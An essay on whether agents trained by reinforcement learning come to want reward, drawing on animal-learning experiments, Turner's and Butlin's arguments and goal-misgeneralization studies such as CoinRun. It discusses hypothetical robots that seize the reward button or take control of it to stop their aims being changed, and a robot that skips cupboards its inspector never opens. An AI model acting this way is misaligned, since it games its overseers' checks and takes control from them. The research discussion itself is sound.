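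Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal has a goal in mind. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind without their having to press. They then made one of the foods repulsive by letting the rats eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it produced no food.

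Rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the food it used to produce than if they had learned to dislike the free food. The lever no longer produced pellets, so they could not have discovered during the test that pressing now had a bad result. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that this lever produces this food and that this food is nasty, which means they had been pressing to get that particular food.

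Adams showed in 1982 that whether rats press a lever because they want the food depends on how long they have been trained. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once the food had become repulsive to them. After 500, they kept pressing at much the same rate, even though they would not eat the food. Reward had built up the behaviour in both groups, and they would have looked much the same during training. But the first group was pressing to get food, while the second was pressing out of a habit that no longer depended on wanting it.

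Dickinson's later work suggests that pleasure and displeasure serve to update an animal's goals. In an experiment that Garson describes, a rat drank sugar water and became nauseous some hours later. The next day it still sought out sugar water. When it tasted the sugar again, it felt sick at once and quickly lost interest. Its body had already associated sugar with sickness, but its goals did not change until it experienced the nausea on tasting the sugar.

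Dickinson thinks that animals like rats have two systems that control behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits tied to the needs of the body. The other represents goals and ways of achieving them, and could easily adopt goals that are bad for the animal. Pleasure and pain connect the two. Sugar water loses its value as a goal when it makes a rat feel sick, and food gains value when it tastes good to a hungry rat. On this view, the animal learns through pleasure what to want, but the things it comes to want are food and water.

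This theory is attractive, and it gives pleasure an important role without making it the only goal. But the experiments on nausea do not prove it. A hedonist can say that the rat wanted sugar water as a means to pleasure, and stopped wanting it when it learned that sugar water now caused nausea. Garson concedes that Dickinson's results fit either interpretation. To decide between them, researchers would need to know whether the rat's desire for sugar water depends on a belief that sugar water is pleasant, and there is no good way to test that in rats.

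### Which motive would make a better parent?

Garson thinks that evolution can help to settle the matter, drawing on an argument from Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others*. Human infants die without years of care, so selection must have given parents some motive to provide it. It could have made parents intrinsically want their children to do well. Or it could have made them want only pleasure, and feel good when their children thrive and bad when they suffer. Sober and Wilson compare these designs by asking whether each was available to our ancestors, how much energy it would use and how reliably it would produce care. They see no difference in availability or energy, since both designs need only ordinary beliefs and desires. But the hedonistic parent has to feel enough distress whenever the child is in trouble, and has to go on believing that helping will relieve it. If either condition fails,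 the child may go without help. A parent who simply wants the child to do well doesn't depend on these conditions, so Sober and Wilson conclude that selection probably produced parents of this kind, who may also want pleasure. They treat the function of care as a task and ask which psychological mechanism would have performed it best. Unlike the fitness inference, this doesn't assume that parents want whatever parental care evolved to achieve, which is surviving offspring. The premise about reliability is disputed, notably by Stich (2006). He argues in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that a hedonistic parent would be just as dependable if the assumption that helping brings relief were as hard to dislodge as the unconscious rules of grammar.

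## The claim that agents trained by reward want reward

Psychological hedonism has a close counterpart in AI, the view that a system trained by reward wants reward. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards to adjust a policy, which takes in a situation and gives a probability for each available action. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

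The claim should be easier to assess for AI than for animals. Morillo and Schroeder had to work out which event in the brain was the reward and what it did, whereas engineers choose the reward and can read the formula that uses it. Researchers still disagree, partly because they define their field in terms of maximising reward, and it is easy to mistake that definition of the problem for a description of what the trained system wants.

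### How a definition became a claim about agents

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines it as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The AI researcher Alex Turner quotes this definition near the start of his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he argues against the idea that trained agents pursue reward. Turner had a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning and had believed the idea himself.

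The definition alone describes a kind of problem, and we can't infer from it what an agent wants, any more than we can infer what a solver wants from a mate-in-two chess puzzle. But Sutton and Barto's textbook goes further. In a passage that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes at length, they explain that an agent may never reach the maximum, and that what matters is that it is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

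The claim that agents trained by reward want reward is defensible if "agent" covers the whole learning system, including the algorithm that adjusts the policy, because such a system tends to collect more reward as it learns. But engineers often stop the training and use the policy as it is. Nothing then adjusts the policy towards more reward, so if anything is still trying to get reward, it has to be the policy itself.

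Turner also takes examples from well-known surveys of the field. According to one, the agent's job is "to find a policy" that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. On this description, maximising is the job of the learning process, and the policy it finds can be the best available without having that job itself. According to another, animals in conditioning experiments learn to choose actions "to obtain rewards and avoid punishments". Here "to" has the ambiguity that Buller found in "in order to". "Rewards" is also ambiguous, because in an animal laboratory the reward is often the food pellet and not a signal in the brain. But the same survey later lists a high average rate of reward among the possible goals, which is closer to what Turner objects to.

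Abel and colleagues point to a habit that makes it easy to slide from "trained by reward" to "wants reward". Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which specifies the situations, actions and rewards, and the chances of moving from one situation to another. They have no standard model of an agent, and treat it as whatever solves the problem. Anyone who describes an agent only by the problem it solves will probably describe its aims that way too.

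The field's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some reward signal. Abel and colleagues accept it only with qualifications. They cite a 2023 proof by Bowling and colleagues that, on a natural reading, a reward signal can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. One condition is that the preferences compare every pair of outcomes, so no reward signal captures the preferences of someone who thinks a walk on the beach and a good breakfast can't be compared. Even if the hypothesis held without exception, it would only mean that a designer can write down any goal as a reward. It would not show that an agent trained with that reward wants it, just as a marking scheme may express exactly what a teacher wants pupils to understand without making the pupils want marks.

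### What "Reward is enough" asserts

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) has a title that sounds like the claim that agents want reward. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One example is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger as low as possible over time. To do this, it has to recognise and handle nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and bluff about the location so that other animals don't steal them. A single reward could therefore explain perception, planning, memory and social skill, whereas other researchers would set up a separate problem for each.

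The hypothesis is about the abilities anything needs to do well in a complicated environment. Silver and colleagues write that their paper "does not delve into the nature of the agent". They also say that a squirrel would need much the same abilities whether it maximised its survival time, maximised its reproductive success or minimised its pain. If that is right, one cannot tell from its abilities which of these things the squirrel wants, or whether it wants any of them.

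Some of their wording does attribute the goal to the agent. They describe a kitchen robot whose "singular goal" is to maximise a reward signal measuring cleanliness, and suggest in a footnote that a person might judge the cleanliness by occasional inspection. The robot would usually behave the same whether its goal was the signal or a clean kitchen. But if it learned which cupboards the inspector never opens, it would have no reason to clean them unless it wanted the kitchen to be clean.

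### One update of a policy

The mathematics of training shows whether a policy has to want reward, or even represent it, in order to learn from it. Take a policy that chooses between two actions, A and B. It stores a number for each, h_A and h_B, and converts them into probabilities:

p(A) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B)).

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose the policy takes action A and earns a reward r. A policy-gradient method, the kind of algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, then makes these changes:

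new h_A = h_A + α · r · (1 − p(A))

new h_B = h_B − α · r · p(B)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how large the steps are. With α = 1 and r = 1, h_A rises to 0.5 and h_B falls to −0.5. The new probability of A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607), or about 73 per cent. The result would have been different with a different reward:

| Reward for action A | Probability of A afterwards |
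|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The reward sets the size and direction of the change, but it is not an input to the policy. The next time the policy chooses, it converts 0.5 and −0.5 into probabilities without using the reward of 1. Deleting every record of the reward would not affect the choice, and the policy would behave the same if someone had typed in 0.5 and −0.5 by hand.

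If the policy takes A again and earns another 1, the probability of A rises to about 82 per cent. The step is smaller because A was already likely. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the updates go in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. This is why researchers say that the method maximises reward, which is an accurate description of the method.

For a neural network the rule has the same form:

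new weights = old weights + α · r · ∇ log p(action | situation).

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely in that situation. Practical versions usually subtract a baseline from r, such as the average reward so far, so that an action becomes more likely only if it does better than average. The policy takes the situation as input, and the reward still only multiplies the change to the weights.

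The update rule therefore allows the policy to represent reward but doesn't require it to. A large network might develop an internal estimate of how its output will score, and if relying on that estimate led to better-rewarded actions, the same rule would strengthen that reliance.

### Turner's case against reward optimizers

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. One of his examples is choosing the reward of eating pizza, without the pizza, over eating pizza without the reward. Because the definition is based on the agent's choices, the agent need not represent reward explicitly.

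This definition makes a vague question about wanting testable, because an experimenter could offer an agent a choice between reward and the task. The choice cannot show whether a want is intrinsic. An agent might choose reward because a high score is useful for something else, or press a reward button from habit, and either could count as a reward optimizer. Still, if an agent consistently chose the task, that would be good evidence that reward was not its main aim.

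Using this definition, Turner makes two claims. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". The second is that reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement that builds ways of thinking into the network than as a measure of how good an outcome is. He acknowledges that designers already treat reward this way when they use reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a result. A designer who gives a robot a point for approaching a bin doesn't think approaching bins is worth anything in itself.

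#### The robot and the button

Much of the argument for the first claim rests on a thought experiment about a robot. A person presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update to the robot's network. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen its ways of dealing with those. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Its past training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of updates, and pressing the button would only make it more inclined to press the button again.

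A reader might object that the robot could think early in training, "if I put this away, I'll get reward", and that the updates would strengthen this thought. Turner answers that if the walls of the room were blue, the robot could equally think that putting rubbish away leads to blue walls, and nobody expects training to produce an agent that wants blue walls. The comparison is not quite fair, because blue walls are particular to one room, whereas reward accompanies success in every room and at every task. Turner recognises this elsewhere in the essay, saying that training on a wide range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might reinforce thinking about reward because such thinking helps with all of them.

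He also describes how a person could become a reward optimizer. If someone thinks about friends and the nearby shop while eating pizza, the reward strengthens those thoughts. But if they are thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, it strengthens that thought instead, and they will act for reward more often. The argument about the robot therefore depends on what the agent is already thinking when the reward comes, and Turner later granted that this matters for language models.

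#### Theorems, selection and self-protection

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward, but Turner argues that they do not apply to real agents. Suppose that a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding. The algorithm would pass the drug's high value back to boarding the plane, and then to buying the ticket, until the person set off. People are not compelled to do this, because they never try most of the things they could do. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner is right that the theorems can't guarantee a reward optimizer, but somebody who has never taken a drug can still hear about its effects and decide to seek it out.

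Another argument that trained agents will want reward is that training selects agents that get more of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, those that seek the goal and those that seek red objects.

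This reply works as long as the robot is rewarded throughout training when, and only when, it does the task. It is weaker if the person sometimes presses the button by mistake, for instance when the robot has pushed the rubbish under a rug. Critics point out that a robot that does whatever gets the button pressed will then get more reward than one that always uses the bin. So the reply depends on how accurately the reward tracks the task, which varies between training set-ups.

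Turner's last main argument is that an intelligent agent would protect the aims it already has. A robot that cares about tidying would foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that the rubbish would then go uncollected. He thinks people avoid addictive pleasures for a similar reason, because they care about things like their dogs and don't want to stop caring about them. This helps explain why an existing want might last, but it assumes that the robot cared about tidying before it cared about reward. His colleague Quintin Pope added that such a robot might take control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its aims. The robot would then be seizing the button because it wanted control, but an observer could easily conclude that it wanted reward.

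#### "Is not" and "need not be"

Turner makes some large concessions. He thinks that some people value reward for its own sake, expects intelligent agents to value it to a lesser degree, and says he holds his model weakly. He also thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were reward, this choice would help qualify people as reward optimizers by his own definition. He doubts that pleasure and reward are the same in the brain, but he doesn't claim to know how they are related.

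His arguments show that reward need not be what a trained agent wants. They give much less support to the claim in the essay's title, which is a general prediction that agents will not want reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later settled on the more modest claim that "it's not tautologically true that reward will be optimized for", and added that some agents might still turn out to optimise reward. The modest claim is well supported, and it is enough to refute the inference that trained agents want reward simply because of how reinforcement learning is defined.

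### Systems that plan with estimates of reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including the widely used algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. A model-free method learns what to do without learning a model of what its actions lead to. The restriction matters because other methods use reward differently.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes R-Max, a planning algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-Max learns two tables, one of the situation to expect after each action and one of the reward to expect in each situation. To choose an action, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards along each, and takes the first step of the sequence with the highest total.

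Suppose a robot using R-Max stands in a hall and looks two steps ahead. Its tables list predicted rewards of 0 for the kitchen and 5 for the pantry beyond it, and 2 for the lounge and 1 for the study beyond that. The totals are 5 and 3, so it goes to the kitchen. If someone changes the pantry's entry from 5 to 1, the totals become 1 and 3, and the robot's next move is to the lounge instead. A policy-gradient network that had learned to go to the pantry would have no such entry to change, and it would keep going there until further training made the trip less likely.

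Q-learning falls in between. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people, used it. For each action in each situation, the algorithm estimates Q, the total reward to expect from then on. After acting, it corrects the estimate using this error:

error = r + γ · (best Q in the next situation) − Q.

The formula extends the prediction error in Schroeder's theory by adding the rewards still to come, which the factor γ discounts slightly. Suppose a door leads to a corridor where turning left earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it turns left, the error is 10 and the estimate for turning left becomes 5. The next time it opens the door, it receives no reward, but the corridor now offers an estimated 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate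 for opening the door rises to 2.25, although opening the door has never directly earned a reward.

| Method | What it uses when choosing | If the reward at the end of a familiar route disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Learned tendencies to act | It keeps taking the route until further training changes it |
| Q-learning | An estimate of future reward for each action | It has to travel the route again, often several times, to lower its estimates |
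| R-Max | Tables of expected results and rewards | It changes course as soon as its reward table changes |

The difference resembles the one that Adams found between rats with little training and rats with a lot.

It is therefore almost literally true that R-Max acts for reward. By Turner's definition, it would become a reward optimizer once its tables listed more reward for pressing a button than for putting rubbish in a bin. But it pursues whatever its model assigns reward to. A chess program that plans ahead and scores checkmate as 1 looks for checkmate. It doesn't consider tampering with the computer memory that holds the score, because its model contains only positions and moves. For a planner to pursue the reward signal itself, its model has to include the signal and ways of getting it without the event that usually produces it.

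#### Whether people and language models are planners

Several critics argue that Turner's restriction leaves out the agents that matter most. People often imagine the results of an important decision before making it. If a café moves, a regular customer who hears about it goes straight to the new address, without first making several failed trips to the old one. Any highly capable AI would presumably have to imagine results in this way too. Some of these critics conclude that a sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue reward, and that people already do, though not very well.

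They are probably right about planning, but the conclusion does not follow. A planner needs a way to rate the outcomes it considers, but the rating need not be a forecast of reward. The customer may rate cafés by the coffee or by who else will be there. R-Max pursues reward because Brafman and Tennenholtz gave it a table of expected rewards to consult, and other planners may consult something else. A critic who thinks people do optimise for reward also has to explain why so many say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine.

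Language models are harder to classify. Developers first train them to predict text, and often use reinforcement learning afterwards. Butlin suggested in 2022 that a chatbot good at predicting how a user would respond could choose its replies for their later effects, if it could also evaluate the conversations that might result. Such a chatbot could plan even if it had been trained with a model-free algorithm, and what it planned for would depend on how it evaluated those conversations.

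"Model-free" describes the training, not the policy it produces. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains a simple network to pull one of two levers, and only the left lever gives reward. If the engineers then stop training and switch the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. Suppose they instead train a network with a memory, give it its recent pulls and rewards as input, and occasionally switch the levers during training. This network can learn to pull the left lever and move to the right one after a few pulls without reward, without any change to its weights. The same kind of update trained both networks, but the second receives reward as an input and has learned to use it.

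Limiting Turner's first claim to model-free methods is therefore not enough to establish it. He would need to limit it to policies that have not learned to predict or respond to reward, and the only way to identify those policies is to examine them.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Other critics think the argument is mostly about an ambiguous word. "The agent" can mean the training algorithm together with the policy, or the policy alone, and the two may have different targets. As with natural selection and fitness, a researcher can say that training searches for policies that get more reward and leave open what those policies pursue. Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the similar point that an agent optimised by reward need not optimise for reward.

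This distinction makes most of the statements that Turner quotes from the surveys defensible, and it exactly fits the mathematics in the example of actions A and B. The algorithm increases expected reward, and the policy consists of two numbers, neither of which represents expected reward. The distinction also makes the title of his essay misleading, because reward is the algorithm's target and may or may not be the policy's.

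But some researchers do seem to hold the stronger view. Turner recounts challenging Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known figures in AI, after a talk at an AI alignment workshop. A reader suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, and that Bengio meant only that training searches for policies that maximise reward. Turner replied that Bengio had said the trained policies themselves would, by default, keep maximising reward in circumstances unlike their training. By Turner's account, Bengio later seemed to retreat from this, though not consistently. If he did hold the stronger view, the distinction between targets does not remove the disagreement, because he was predicting what the policy would do.

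### Butlin's account of functions and goals

Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a history of learning can give a system a goal. His argument is the most careful defence of something like the reward inference for AI, and it begins with Dretske's theory of action. In one example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets. A state in its visual system correlates with red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking because of that correlation. Dretske holds that this is enough to make the pecking an action.

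Butlin thinks Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning, in which the training algorithm compares each answer with the correct one. A pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore passes the test, but it doesn't seem to be an agent or to pursue anything.

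According to Butlin, AlexNet has no way of using one output to improve its later opportunities. Its answer about one picture does not affect which picture comes next. DQN's moves in a game do affect what it faces next, and its training accounts for this by crediting the moves that made later points possible. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process with two features. The process must be sensitive to how outputs lead to later inputs, and it must function to promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes, such as complete games.

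Butlin's account of goals follows from this. If training preserves a feature of a system because of its effects, that feature has a function, as an evolved trait does. However, only a whole system interacts with its environment over an episode. Butlin says a system has greater reward as its goal if learning has shaped the whole system's outputs because of what they contribute to reward over the episode. DQN and R-Max have this goal. AlexNet has functional parts but no goal. The policy that chose between A and B also has no goal, even though reward shaped it, because its choices never changed the situation it faced.

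The account also gives a reason to say that a rubbish-collecting robot's goal is reward, not tidiness. The robot's habits survived training because they led to reward, and tidiness helped only because the person pressed the button in response to it. On this reading of "goal", the reward inference is valid for a large class of AI systems.

#### Whether the goal predicts a choice

Butlin means his account to explain what makes a system's activity successful or unsuccessful. It is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. A game-playing system that throws away points has done badly by the standard its training established, whatever is going on inside it.

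The difference shows when the system faces Turner's choice. Imagine two robots that trained in the same way but started with different random weights. During training, binned rubbish and button presses always went together. Afterwards, each robot can either press the button itself or bin rubbish for no reward. One presses the button and the other bins the rubbish. Both have reward as their goal in Butlin's sense, because the same kind of learning shaped them, so the second robot has failed by its own standard. But assuming that the second robot wants rubbish in bins would better predict what it does next.

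In one of Butlin's cases, engineers know what a trained agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a copy that does the same. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, and so has no goals in his sense, because its training was not sensitive to what its outputs led to. But a perfect copy would make the same choice as the original in every test, including the choice between the button and the bin. So on his view, one system can have reward as a goal and another lack it even though they would always behave the same way.

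Butlin accepts that agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions, so this does not refute his account as a theory of success and failure. But it means that his "goal" is closer to a function of the whole system than to an intrinsic want. The account supports some predictions. In a kitchen like the one where it trained, a robot with reward as its goal should pass up a small reward now if that leads to a larger one later. However, a robot that wanted rubbish in bins would do the same there, leaving one piece on the floor for now to reach a room with ten.

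## Game agents that pursued something other than what was rewarded

The only way to find out whether a robot is pursuing reward or tidiness is to change the kitchen it trained in. In 2021, researchers made an equivalent change to a video game, and an agent that had reliably reached its reward during training began to run past it.

### The moved coin

In the platform game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play the game using PPO, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The researchers then put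 the coin in random places that the agent could still reach. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, which makes its success rate hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in the way. The difference of 3.63 points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

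Koch's team also trained agents on levels where the coin was somewhere other than the end 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. The more often the coin was moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test, and 2 per cent was enough to cut these failures by about two thirds. In those levels, running to the end without the coin earned nothing, so getting the coin and running to the end no longer always earned the same reward.

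Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, call this failure goal misgeneralization. A system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its intended goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. Koch's team adopted the term and retitled their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The failure differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way the designers didn't intend. The CoinRun agent scored badly, even though the reward specified exactly what the designers wanted. The DeepMind paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, reports the same result in CoinRun and adds that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make agents go for it anywhere.

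### Four descriptions of the same agent

Before anyone moved the coin, at least four descriptions fitted the agent equally well.

| Description | Does it fit what happened when the coin moved? |
|---|---|
| It wants reward | Yes, if it expects reward at the right-hand end |
| It wants the coin | No, unless it expects the coin at the right-hand end and can't recognise it elsewhere |
| It wants to reach the right-hand end | Yes |
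| It has habits and no wants | Yes |

The experiment counts most heavily against the idea that the agent wanted the coin. But such a test only works if the agent notices that the coin has moved, and this agent may not have noticed the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a more capable agent take over whenever a CoinRun agent was especially uncertain about which action to take. This happened mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely near the misplaced coin. The agent may have noticed that there was no coin at the wall, but a simpler explanation is that training levels had always ended there, so it had never learned what to do next.

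Trinh's team then trained a second network to decide when the more capable agent should take over. When this network received the game image, it handed over control 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the features computed in the first agent's second-to-last layer, it handed over control less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent), and seemed to be responding to ledges instead. The first agent apparently no longer represented the coin by the time it chose a move. An agent that doesn't represent coins can't want them, so this strengthens the case against describing the agent as wanting coins. The agent also probably never weighed the coin against the right-hand end and preferred the end.

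Moving the coin can't rule out that the agent wanted reward. Reaching the right-hand end had always brought reward in training, so an agent that wanted reward and had learned only that connection would also run right. The agent couldn't discover its mistake during the test, because the network had no memory and its only input was the current image.

These limitations also make it unlikely that the agent had any concept of reward. The nearest thing in the system was the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward to help with training but doesn't choose actions. Koch and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not the coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent guided by these estimates should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times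 it got there, so the critic's estimates weren't what guided its movements.

Moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end, but reaching the coin still brought reward. An agent trained with the coin in many places does go to the coin, but it could therefore be pursuing either the coin or the reward. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires a choice between the two, which doesn't occur in CoinRun.

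#### A want to go right, or a habit of going right

With the permeable wall, the agent kept going after it reached the right-hand end, which suggests that "it keeps moving right" is a more accurate description than "it wants to reach the right-hand end." Moving right could easily be a habit, and Koch's team didn't claim otherwise. They count a system as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does, whether or not the system represents the goal, so goal misgeneralization in this sense can happen to a system with no wants.

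In the later version of the paper, they did try to separate agents from mere devices by calculating how likely a path through a grid would be if the mover were heading for some square, and how likely if it were following a fixed rule. If both are equally plausible beforehand, then

probability of an agent = p(path if agent) / (p(path if agent) + p(path if device)).

The result was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to a goal's old position, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route. But the researchers generated these paths themselves rather than taking them from a trained network, and their devices responded only to the kind of square directly in front of them. A rule such as "go right, and jump if there is a gap ahead" could use much more of the picture without the agent wanting anything.

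Trained agents can succeed by following such rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy, represented as a human-readable decision tree, that consistently solved a grid game in which the goal and some lava were always in the same places. The tree contained little more than instructions to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. The CoinRun agent coped far better with unfamiliar levels, but a larger collection of rules might explain that too.

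### Cheese, keys and gems

In another of Koch and colleagues' games, the agent received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests brought reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, which it already had. If the agent wanted anything, it no longer wanted keys only to open chests. Like people's taste for sugar, its tendency to collect keys continued after it stopped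 serving its original purpose.

Another agent, trained to find a yellow gem, nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game and traced such choices to an arbitrary reliance on particular colour channels, rather than a preference for colour over shape. The agents' images consisted of separate red, green and blue channels, and an agent could often find its target using just one of them. Agents trained identically except for the random numbers used to set their starting weights and order their levels sometimes preferred different objects. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one chose a white gem over a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

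The two robots imagined in the discussion of Butlin's theory, which had the same training but later made different choices, therefore have real counterparts. Knowing exactly what an agent was rewarded for may not be enough to predict what it will pursue.

### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inside of another maze agent that Langosco's team had trained. During its training, the cheese had been anywhere in the top right-hand 5 × 5 squares, not always in the corner itself. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the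 cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance made a difference even though the agent couldn't walk through walls, which suggests that it was more attracted to cheese that looked close.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. The researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used them, they replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers, at the corresponding point in one channel.

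This control worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than changing all 11 channels, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese.

Watching the agent could not show whether it was tracking the cheese, because an agent that often reaches the cheese might do so by accident, as the CoinRun agent did with coins. In these experiments, Mini's team showed that the maze network represented where the cheese was and that this representation helped to steer the agent, which rules out a pure habit of heading for the top right. The agent was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, depending on the maze, which suggests that it is a mistake to ask which one it was after.

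It is harder to say whether the network wanted the cheese. A map of where the cheese is resembles a belief more than a want, and the researchers found that subtracting the network's response to cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They had changed where the cheese appeared to be, whereas the experimenters who made rats ill changed how much the rats valued the food. Similarly, leading a moth around with a lamp doesn't show that the moth wants light for its own sake. The cheese experiments weren't designed to look for a representation of reward, so they don't rule one out.

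### How much variety is enough

Despite the CoinRun results, a few unusual levels may not always correct an agent's goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose that reaching the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores 0, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. An agent that always runs to the corner averages 0.99. Training that stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave this agent unchanged.

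In the researchers' own games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent this. In the keys-and-chests game, the threshold was again about 10 per cent. Evidently, no fixed amount of variety works in every game.

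Choosing levels by regret, the best achievable score minus the agent's actual score, gave better results. An agent that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't, so a program that selects mazes with high regret will keep giving this agent the ones it fails. With this method, 1 per cent was enough in the corner game. But in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable score from the agent's own attempts, which were rarely good enough to reveal how much higher the agent could score.

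### From small networks to language models

The game agents were small networks that learned everything they knew from one game. Language models learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, but they can still pick up on the wrong feature. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Spurious Tool Use*, with an experiment much like the moved coin. They trained a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, with web search and a Python interpreter available. In one version, every factual question carried an irrelevant label that looked like a reference to a web index. When they then put the label on school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent without the label.

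Attaching code-like labels to the maths problems in training produced no comparable rise in needless use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model barely improved at maths, so it had not learned a reliable use of Python that the label could trigger. But code-like labels on factual questions also had little effect on searching, although the model had learned to search well. A label's meaning evidently affects how a language model responds to it, whereas the CoinRun agent had no prior knowledge of what coins are for.

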